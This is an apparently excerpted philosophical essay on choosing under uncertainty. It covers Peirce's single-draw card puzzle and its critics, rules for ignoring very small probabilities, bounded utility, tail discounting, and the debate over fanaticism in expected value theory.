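Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, accepts stochastic dominance as a backup when expected values fail, but thinks it absurd to replace expected value with it altogether. He worries that it does not rank two options by rationality if neither dominates the other. This is a serious problem when there is little background uncertainty. Tarsney acknowledges that, without background uncertainty, his principle permits choosing a 0.51 chance of saving 10 people over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. He thinks real agents can usually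 avoid this result because they are very unsure how much value the world contains.

Online commenters on the paper have questioned whether enough of that background uncertainty is independent of the choice. Someone who is unsure how much animal suffering matters is unsure about the value of much of the world. If she is deciding whether to help animals, the same doubt affects the value of her options, so she cannot treat all of it as background, and only the part that is independent of her choice can support the argument.

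The argument also requires the agent to care about the total. Someone who cares instead about the difference she makes can ignore the background and prefer Safe because it guarantees that she adds 4. If the original table already includes everything the agent cares about, as the definition of an outcome requires, there is no background to add. Safe then guarantees a total of 4, and Balanced does not dominate it.

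## Why should probability guide a single choice at all?

Tarsney's argument assumes that a higher probability of reaching a given total is better. Nearly everyone accepts this, but someone who chooses only once may ask why. If a probability is just the proportion of successes in a long series of draws, it describes a series that this person will never make.

Charles Peirce raised the problem in March 1878, in an article called *The Doctrine of Chances*, which is also in his essay collection *Chance, Love, and Logic*. He imagines a man who must draw one card from either of two packs:

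| Pack | Red cards | Black cards | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly red** | 25 | 1 | 25/26, about 0.96 |
| **Mostly black** | 1 | 25 | 1/26, about 0.04 |

Peirce imagines a man who must draw a single card from one of two packs, one mostly red and the other mostly black. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card everlasting misery. Peirce thinks it would be foolish not to prefer the mostly red pack, but it is hard to say what reason the man has to prefer it when he will never draw again.

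### How much depends on the answer

With only two outcomes, the man doesn't have to average utilities, so rejecting expected utility doesn't remove the problem. The mostly red pack stochastically dominates the other and has the better median outcome. Buchak's rule favours it too, as long as *r* gives more weight to 25/26 than to 1/26.

Without probabilities, though, he has no reason to prefer either pack. Suppose he will get the top card of whichever pack he chooses. There are then four states:

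| Top of mostly red pack | Top of mostly black pack | Probability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Black | 625/676 | Mostly red |
| Red | Red | 25/676 | Equal |
| Black | Black | 25/676 | Equal |
| Black | Red | 1/676 | Mostly black |

Each pack is better in one of the four states, so neither statewise dominates the other. Both have the same best and worst outcomes, so maximin, maximax and Hurwicz's rule rank them equally. Minimax regret does too, because with either pack the man might miss the felicity the other would have brought. Even the Laplace rule produces a tie if he treats the four states as equally probable.

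An agent who rejects expected utility because probabilities mean nothing for a single draw must therefore also reject the other rules that use them. If the 0.3 probability of a B ticket is no reason to take Balanced, the 0.6 probability of an A ticket is no reason to take Likely. The same doubt affects the step in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof where the agent prefers a 90% chance of the best outcome to a 50% chance. That step relies on independence, which is itself a condition on preferences between probabilities.

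### What the long run offers someone with one draw

Peirce defines the probability of an argument as the proportion of cases in which arguments of that kind lead from true premises to a true conclusion. The argument from "I am drawing from the mostly red pack" to "my card will be red" succeeds 25 times in 26, but the man draws only one card, which will be either red or black.

Peirce argues that if the man took the mostly red pack and drew the black card, he could say that he had acted reasonably, but this would only show that his reason was worthless. If he drew a red card, he couldn't say that he might have drawn a black one from the other pack. This is because, for Peirce, "if A, then B" is true because of what happens whenever A happens, and nothing else in this man's life is like this draw.

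A longer life doesn't solve the problem, because everyone takes a finite number of risks and the results may not match the probabilities. Peirce illustrates this with the martingale, a betting system in which a gambler stakes $1 and doubles the stake after every loss. The first win always leaves him $1 ahead, but a gambler with $1,023 can't double again after ten losses in a row. If each bet has an even chance of winning, he has about a 63% chance of losing ten in a row before he wins another $1,023. An insurance company faces the same danger over a longer period. People die before their luck is certain to run out or their results are certain to settle at the expected proportions.

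### An unlimited community

Peirce concludes that people can reason logically only if their interests extend beyond themselves to a community without limits. This community must include every race of beings with whom they could ever have intellectual contact and reach beyond the present geological epoch. If countless members of this community face the two packs and choose the mostly red one, about 25 in 26 will draw a red card. Someone who cares equally about all of them has a reason to care about that proportion.

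The man need not be so selfless. He only has to see that such a person would be logical, and choose as that person would. Peirce compares the selfless person to a soldier who runs to scale a wall, knowing that he will probably be shot but also that the fort will fall if the whole regiment charges. Nobody has reason to believe that the community will last for ever, so Peirce asks only for the hope that it will. He likens the sentiments that logic requires to charity, faith and hope.

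This explains why it would be good if everyone took the mostly red pack, but not why this man should. Suppose a thousand other people will draw from mostly red packs whatever he does. About 960 of them will draw a red card, whichever pack he picks. His choice affects only his own fate, so he still needs a reason that applies to a single case. Thinking of his choice as a policy for the whole community doesn't give him one, because he is choosing only for himself.

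In *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, written a generation later, Peirce still held that people cannot be logical if their supreme desire is the well-being of any existing person or group. But he called his earlier definition of probability "manifestly wrong" because it counts actual occurrences. Someone might throw a die and then dissolve it in nitric acid, leaving no further throws to count. He now thought that a probability is the ratio there *would* be in an endless run. This definition is better because it allows a pack to have a probability of yielding a red card even if nobody draws from it twice. But it doesn't help the man with the cards, because draws that would have happened have even less bearing on his own fate than draws that other people really make.

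### Putnam's objection

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam both commented on the puzzle, according to Cheng's *Peirce's Puzzle and Logical Sentiment*. In *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, Putnam retells the case with 25 cards in each pack, giving odds of 24 to 1. He suggests that anyone who finds immortality troubling can imagine an easy death and a hard one instead.

As Putnam puts it, the man's problem is how to get eternal felicity this time, not how to get it 24 times out of 25. Telling him that he will *probably* get it from the better pack just repeats the advice. Telling him that it is reasonable to expect what is probable doesn't help much either, because "reasonable" here seems to be another word for "probable".

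Putnam finds Peirce's solution incredible because it makes the man an altruist who supports a rule for the good of mankind. Putnam admits that if he faced torture, he would think first of avoiding it himself. Peirce has a partial reply, since he never claims that people reason this way. He says a man who is no logician will take the mostly red pack out of habit.

But this reply doesn't answer another of Putnam's objections. If the only reason to follow probabilities were success over many choices, that reason would weaken as a person grew old and had fewer choices left. Yet a dying patient who can have one last operation has as much reason as anyone to prefer the surgeon who is more likely to succeed.

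Putnam concludes that people have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which they can't derive from the long run or from anyone's welfare. He thinks this obligation is real, though not moral. He can't explain it any further, and borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of reaching bedrock, where his spade is turned. He adds that explanations may stop here now without having to stop here for ever.

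In *Probability as a Guide to Life*, Beebee and Papineau (1997) reach a similar conclusion about bets. A good bet can lose, and so can any finite series of good bets. They argue that we can say only that a good bet will probably make money, or more generally that it has the highest expected utility.

The words "more generally" go well beyond the card case, which supports only an obligation to prefer the more probable of two chances at the same good. The case doesn't show whether a 0.3 probability of gaining 6 outweighs a 0.7 probability of losing 1, which is what the agent must decide when it compares Balanced with Safe. People who use medians or Buchak's rule also act on the probabilities, so calling averaging a basic obligation is a further claim, and far fewer people find it obvious.

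### Predicting a short run

About four decades before Beebee and Papineau, the philosopher Wesley Salmon hoped to find a justification. His *The short run* (1955) begins with the card case and argues that the whole significance of probability theory depends on solving it, because otherwise nobody can say why knowing a probability is useful in a practical decision.

In *The Predictive Inference*, Salmon (1957) explains that the earlier article took long-run probabilities as known and tried to justify a rule for applying them. The rule is to predict that an outcome's proportion in a small number of new cases will be close enough to its long-run probability for practical purposes. For 2,600 draws from the mostly red pack, returning the card each time, the prediction is about 2,500 red cards, and the actual number will usually be within 20 of that.

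For a single draw, the proportion of red cards can only be 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.96 is wrong by 0.04 if the card is red and by 0.96 if it is black, so the man who follows the rule should expect red. But if the rule is defended on the grounds that it usually works, he can ask why this matters to him when he will use it only once, which was the original question. Salmon also notes that his argument had to assume that long-run probabilities "mature in the long run", which is also an assumption about many cases.

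Beebee and Papineau report that Salmon later tied rational belief to the chance of the individual event and treated other probabilities as estimates of that chance. They object that such an estimate relies on the probabilities it is meant to explain. In the card case, the top card is either red or black after the shuffle, so its chance of being red is 1 or 0. The man can reach 25/26 only by averaging 1 and 0, with weights of 25/26 and 1/26.

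### Probability as confidence

If a probability is a degree of belief, the man does not need the long run to make sense of it. His 25/26 is how confident he is that this particular card will be red.

This also suggests why he should prefer the more probable good. If being more confident in one event than another means preferring that a prize depend on it, as in Savage's theorem, then the man's preference for the mostly red pack is part of his being more confident in it. If someone said that he wanted only felicity and was almost sure the mostly red pack would bring it, but calmly chose the mostly black pack, we would doubt that he had described his beliefs or desires correctly. This connection between belief, desire and choice doesn't depend on how many choices someone has left.

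This seems the best of the answers, and it may explain why Putnam found nothing more basic to derive his obligation from. But it has a drawback. If confidence is nothing but a preference between bets, the advice to "choose what you think will probably succeed" can't correct anyone, because any choice just shows what the person was confident of. If confidence is a separate state of mind, people can have it and fail to act on it, as they sometimes do through panic or confusion. A defender can reply that such failures must be exceptions, since a person whose choices never fitted their beliefs and desires would hardly have beliefs or desires at all.

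The answer also doesn't settle how confident the man should be. Beebee and Papineau describe Betty, who believes to degree 0.9 that ordinary coins will land heads. She might stake £8 to win £1 on heads, because the bet has an expected gain of 10p by her degree of belief, although it has an expected loss of £3.50 if the coin is fair. Betty maximises expected utility by her own degrees of belief, and she need not believe anything false about how coins behave. Likewise, a man who felt 90% sure of drawing red from the mostly black pack would be consistent in choosing that pack.

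To criticise him, we need a principle that connects confidence with facts about the cards. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that someone who knows an event's present chance, and nothing else relevant, should have that same degree of confidence that it will happen. Beebee and Papineau prefer to match confidence to the event's objective probability given what the agent knows about the set-up. They imagine Elspeth, who thinks everything is determined in advance, so that the chance of heads on the next toss of a coin is already 0 or 1. But she has found in many trials that coins of this make land heads 90% of the time, and it seems right for her to be 0.9 confident of heads.

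The man should look at the top card first if he can. Beebee and Papineau illustrate the value of looking with an example in which a ball is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Someone offers you a bet that wins you £3 if the ball is in the first box and loses you £2 if it isn't. If you must decide at once, you should decline, because you would lose 33p on average. If you can open the third box before deciding, you should accept the bet whenever that box is empty. This plan has an expected gain of 33p, calculated from the probabilities you have before you look. So the value of more information doesn't make it a mistake to act on those probabilities when you can't get any more.

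None of this explains why confidence should match the proportion of red cards. The man could say that he has no reason to expect one card more than another, so he should divide his confidence equally between the 26 cards. This reasoning doesn't refer to any other draws, but it assumes that the cards are equally likely, rather than the colours. If he treated the colours as equally likely, red would have a probability of one half in both packs. His best reason for treating the cards as equally likely is that shuffling doesn't favour any of them, and people know this partly from having shuffled many packs. The long run therefore gives him evidence about his one draw, even though he will never see its results.

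Many one-time choices come with no such evidence. Beebee and Papineau imagine a black box that makes coins. If you know nothing else about the box, they think no degree of belief that its next coin will land heads is objectively correct, because coin-making machines have too little in common. Someone deciding whether to marry may be in a similar position. She can still act on how confident she is that the marriage will be happy, but there may be no objective probability for her confidence to match.

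## May someone who chooses once ignore very unlikely outcomes?

A person can use probabilities to make a single choice and still want to ignore the smallest ones. Few people consider the chance of a meteorite strike when they plan a walk. Someone who will choose only once might go further and ignore any state they don't expect to occur, however good or bad its outcome would be.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, took this position in the thread *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*. The commenter claimed to maximise utility rather than expected utility, and offered the problem below as evidence. X is a quantity of some good, such as lives saved, and the commenter's utility is proportional to X. This report adds the names of the options.

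| Option | Common state (all remaining probability) | Rare state (1 in 10 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | 5X | X |
| **Jackpot** | X | an enormous amount |

The enormous amount is a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write the number out in full. The commenter would take Steady if the choice came once and Jackpot if it came an unknown number of times. The commenter reasons that only one state will occur when the choice comes once, so a state they don't expect to see can be ignored. Over many repetitions, that state may well occur.

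If utility is proportional to X, Jackpot has the higher expected utility both times. Steady's expected utility is almost exactly 5, and Jackpot's exceeds that once the amount in the rare state is more than about 40 billion.

### What the rule leaves open

Under the rule, an agent making a one-time choice drops every set of states whose probability is below a threshold, ε, and compares the options on the remaining states. In a repeated choice, the agent keeps a state if there are enough repetitions to expect it at least once. For the rare state, that takes 10 billion repetitions, and even then the state has only a 63% chance of occurring. So "an unknown number of times" must mean billions of times.

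The rule seems complete in this problem because only one state remains, which leaves a choice between a certain 5X and a certain X. In the example with four options, a threshold of 0.2 removes state C but keeps A and B. Safe and Balanced then dominate Long shot, but no option dominates Safe, Likely or Balanced. Maximin picks Safe, the median picks Likely, and the average over the remaining states picks Balanced. The agent therefore still needs a rule for the states it keeps, so ignoring unlikely states is not an alternative to averaging. The philosophers who defend thresholds mostly use expected utility for those states.

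A threshold of 0.35 causes a different problem. States B and C, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, are each below the threshold, but their combined probability is 0.4. If the agent drops both, it takes Likely and disregards a 0.4 chance of getting nothing. If it can drop only one, Likely has the best average without B and Balanced has the best average without C, but the rule doesn't determine which state to drop.

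*A Comment on Expected Utility Theory*, another LessWrong post, proposes a similar rule. In its example, people chose between a guaranteed $250,000 and a 10% chance of $10 million, and more than 85% took the guaranteed money. The post concludes that when a choice is not repeated and one scenario is overwhelmingly likely, which it takes to mean a probability of about 0.9, people should pick the option that is best in that scenario.

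This rule selects the $250,000 because the gamble will probably pay nothing. But for the same reason, it would select a guaranteed $1 over a 10% chance of $10 million, which is surely a mistake. As commenters on the post point out, expected utility can explain the original preference without this rule. Someone who values $10 million less than ten times as much as $250,000 will choose the $250,000, and can still prefer the gamble to $1.

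### Problems with a fixed threshold

Suppose a box holds 1,000 numbered tickets and an agent ignores any state with a probability below 0.01. Each ticket has a probability of 0.001, so an agent that treats every ticket as a state ignores them all and has nothing left to compare. If it groups the tickets in twenties, each group has a probability of 0.02 and it ignores none. Averaging gives the same result however the agent divides the states.

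Even a very low probability threshold can exclude every possible future. In a hundred draws from the box with states A, B and C, the most likely complete record is a hundred A tickets, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10²². If each record counts as a state, an agent who ignores states less likely than 1 in 10²² ignores all of them.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) considers a solution that treats outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. An option that brings a utility of 4 on all 1,000 tickets would then keep its value, but one that brings a different utility on each ticket, all between 4 and 4.001, would still have every outcome ignored. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a length of happy life chosen at random between zero and one year, where every exact length has a probability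 of zero.

The rule can also conflict with dominance. Suppose a third option brings 5X in the common state and the enormous amount in the rare one. It dominates Steady, but an agent that has dropped the rare state is indifferent between them. The agent could use dropped states to break ties, but this wouldn't help if Steady brought very slightly more than 5X in the common state. There would then be no tie, and the agent would choose Steady, giving up its chance of the enormous amount for a tiny gain.

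The same applies to dangers. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that agents who exclude a state from consideration stop caring how probable it is or how bad its outcomes are. For example, someone who ignores the chance of a house fire would not pay even a penny for a smoke alarm.

Small risks also add up. If someone ignores a 0.005 risk of disaster in each of 1,000 independent choices, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The commenter's rule would count the risk if these were repetitions of one choice, since about five disasters would be expected. But they could be a thousand different choices, each made once. The rule must either count different choices as repetitions, which would mean that hardly anyone ever makes a one-time choice, or let the person ignore risks that together make a disaster almost certain.

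Someone who really has only one choice in a lifetime avoids this problem, but a group of such people can still face it. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.005 chance of success. If every operator ignores that chance and avoids the small sacrifice of trying, the asteroid will almost certainly hit. If they all try, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. An operator could avoid the mistake by considering what the whole group can achieve, but her choice would then depend on how many strangers have a similar system, even though she has no influence over them.

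### A utility function that gives the same answers

Another participant in the LessWrong thread replied that the commenter's two answers are compatible with expected utility, provided that utility is not proportional to X. The commenter asked how a curved utility function could lead to different choices in single and repeated problems. Here is one that does. Let *x* be the total amount received, in units of X, and let its utility be:

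*u*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1,000,000)

This function always rises with *x* but never reaches 1, so it is *bounded*. Suppose that the agent must commit to one option for all the plays. Its expected utilities are:

| Option | One play | 100 billion plays |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | about 0.000005 | about 0.999998 |
| **Jackpot** | about 0.000001 | more than 0.999999999 |

In a single play, the enormous amount can add at most 1 to the agent's utility, so a 1 in 10 billion chance of it adds at most 0.0000000001. The extra 4X that Steady almost certainly brings adds 40,000 times as much.

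Over 100 billion plays, Steady brings a total of about 500 billion, which leaves the agent's utility two millionths short of 1. Jackpot has about a 99.995% chance of hitting the rare state at least once, and a single hit raises the agent's utility almost to 1. Even without a hit, Jackpot brings a total of 100 billion, which leaves the agent's utility only ten millionths short of 1. The agent prefers Steady for up to about 16 billion plays, and Jackpot after that.

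This doesn't conflict with Samuelson's theorem about refusing a series of bets, because an agent that already had more than about 40 billion X would take Jackpot even if it could play only once.

The calculation shows that a bounded utility function could explain both answers. The commenter had ruled this out because the rare state matters again in a repeated problem. The commenter also challenged readers to construct a series of bets that would exploit these preferences. Nobody could do so from the two answers alone, because an agent that satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms could give both. The commenter can still value every life equally, but a number that measures this value is then not a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

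Further choices can show whether an agent has a bounded utility function or a threshold. Suppose that it values one prize at 1 and another at 2, so it prefers a 60% chance of the larger prize to a guarantee of the smaller. If both probabilities are divided by 1,000, an agent that maximises expected utility still prefers the larger prize, at 0.06%, to the smaller, at 0.1%. An agent with a threshold of 0.08% ignores the chance of the larger prize and switches to the smaller. This switch violates the independence axiom, and the agent can be exploited by a money pump. Kosonen considers this perhaps the most challenging problem for threshold rules, though a money pump needs a sequence of choices.

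### How small is small enough?

The idea of ignoring small probabilities is much older than these online discussions. In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it as a solution to his own St Petersburg game. The naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. He thought reasonable people ignore that possibility. The philosopher Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's.

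These comparisons show that people disregard such risks when doing so makes little difference, which doesn't mean the risks have no weight. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is a good reason to make a will. If he ignored the risk every day because it was below the threshold, he would never make one.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people may ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. He argues that in certain cases, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Two such cases are the St Petersburg game and *Pascal's Mugging*. In the second, a stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. The stranger is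 almost certainly lying, but if utility has no upper limit, he can increase the promise until paying him has the higher expected utility.

Monton concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities. According to Kosonen, Monton suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself and thinks that others may reasonably choose a different one. With that threshold, the commenter would have to count the rare state, because its probability is 200,000 times the threshold. The philosopher Nicholas Smith takes the weaker position that people may ignore very small probabilities but need not.

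A related proposal is to ignore whatever you know will not happen and then maximise expected utility. This is close to the commenter's reason for ignoring the rare state. But Kosonen shows that you can lose such knowledge. Suppose one lottery ticket pays a great prize for guessing all seven numbers, and another pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. You know the seven-number ticket will lose, but not that the five-number ticket will, so you prefer the five-number ticket. If you then learn that you guessed at least five correctly, you no longer know the seven-number ticket will lose, and you would swap. You would therefore pay now to stop yourself from swapping later. Someone who chooses a ticket only once avoids this problem, but still has to decide how probable something must be to count as known. Expecting not to see a state is not enough reason to ignore it, because most people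 who insure their homes don't expect a fire.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the threshold rule, called *tail discounting*. The agent sets aside an outcome if the probability of doing at least that well, or of doing that badly or worse, is below the threshold. The agent then averages the remaining outcomes and uses these tails only to break ties. With a threshold of 0.15, Long shot loses its 20 and scores 1, while Safe, Likely and Balanced keep their original averages of 4, 3.6 and 5.1. The rule also works for the 1,000 different tickets, because the agent drops only the best few and the worst few. It is an extreme form of Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, and it respects dominance.

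Even so, the exact threshold matters too much. With a threshold of 0.00001, any guaranteed amount is worse than a 0.000011 chance of something sufficiently large, but a chance just below the threshold counts for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might make this less objectionable. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method, including tail discounting, leads either to choices like those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid this.

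### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a person on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that brings ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999:

| Offers accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
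| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each offer looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such choices must have one of three features:

- **Recklessness:** for any guaranteed finite payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough that the agent should prefer that chance of it.
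- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** the theory's ranking of options sometimes breaks transitivity.

Suppose an agent values every year equally, ignores probabilities below 0.01 and otherwise maximises expected utility. It accepts 4,602 offers and refuses the next. It is timid because no number of years would make it accept that last small reduction in probability, yet it has already accepted a 99% chance of dying at once. An agent with the bounded utility function above, applied to years of life, seems far more sensible. It accepts nine offers and keeps a 0.991 chance of a billion years.

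But a bounded utility function also makes an agent timid, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has serious drawbacks. Suppose a machine has a 0.1 chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer adjusts it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. This seems clearly better. The engineer makes a thousand such adjustments in all, each of which multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. The machine then has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A sufficiently timid agent prefers the original machine, so it must reject one of the adjustments or give up transitivity.

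Bounded utility can also make a choice depend on things it doesn't affect. With the function above, the commenter should take Steady if few lives have been saved elsewhere, but Jackpot if more than about 40 billion have. Beckstead and Thomas think it strange that events in remote galaxies could matter to such a choice. The bound can even make a choice depend on what would happen in very unlikely states. They imagine a utopia whose records describe a long and happy past, so that the value of the world is already close to its maximum. Benefiting everyone alive would then add almost nothing. It could be better to choose an option that benefits only a few people, and does so only if an improbable conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

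### Is ignoring long shots ever a mistake?

Philosophers often call recklessness *fanaticism*. Tarsney defines it as the view that, however small a chance is, people are rationally required to prefer that chance of a great enough good to a lesser good for certain. Anti-fanaticism requires the opposite preference for some small enough chances. Tarsney concedes that intuitions about particular cases favour anti-fanaticism, but some arguments for fanaticism don't rely on such intuitions.

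Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), sets out an argument based on stochastic dominance. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 11. On a distant planet that you can't affect, somewhere between 0 and 10 lives will be saved. The number is 0 with a probability of 0.1, in exactly the state where your gamble would succeed, and each number from 1 to 10 has a probability of 0.09. The probabilities of reaching various totals across both planets are:

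| Total of at least | Save one for certain | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The gamble stochastically dominates the certain rescue. If events on the distant planet are irrelevant to your choice, the gamble must also be better when you ignore them. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 lives, with up to a million saved on the other planet, and for any smaller probability. Anyone who prefers the certain rescue must therefore reject stochastic dominance or accept that uncertainty about a distant planet can affect what they should do here. Neither the argument nor the replies to it depend on how often you face the choice.

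The philosopher J. S. Russell showed that the claim that distant events are irrelevant conflicts with stochastic dominance if it also covers options with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a single series of coin flips determines the prize in two St Petersburg games, one on each planet. In the alternative, another coin flip picks one planet to receive 1, and the other planet receives 1 less than twice the St Petersburg prize. Each planet then has the same chances as in a St Petersburg game with every prize reduced by 1, which is worse than the original game by stochastic dominance. But the two amounts always add up to two full prizes, so the total is no worse. A defender of fanaticism can restrict the claim to cases where events on the two planets are independent. Kosonen reports that this version avoids Russell's contradiction and, given stochastic dominance, still leads to fanaticism.

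Fanaticism has serious problems too. A fanatic would give up whatever they had won in the St Petersburg game, and pay extra, to play again. Fanatics also become preoccupied with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any guaranteed good, the same chance of an infinite good must be better too. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics would have to keep looking for actions that make infinite value very slightly more likely, since nobody can be completely sure that it is impossible.

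Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive, so Smith's view that people may ignore very small probabilities could still be right. But the commenter's reason for ignoring them is weak, because only one state occurs in each draw of a long series too.
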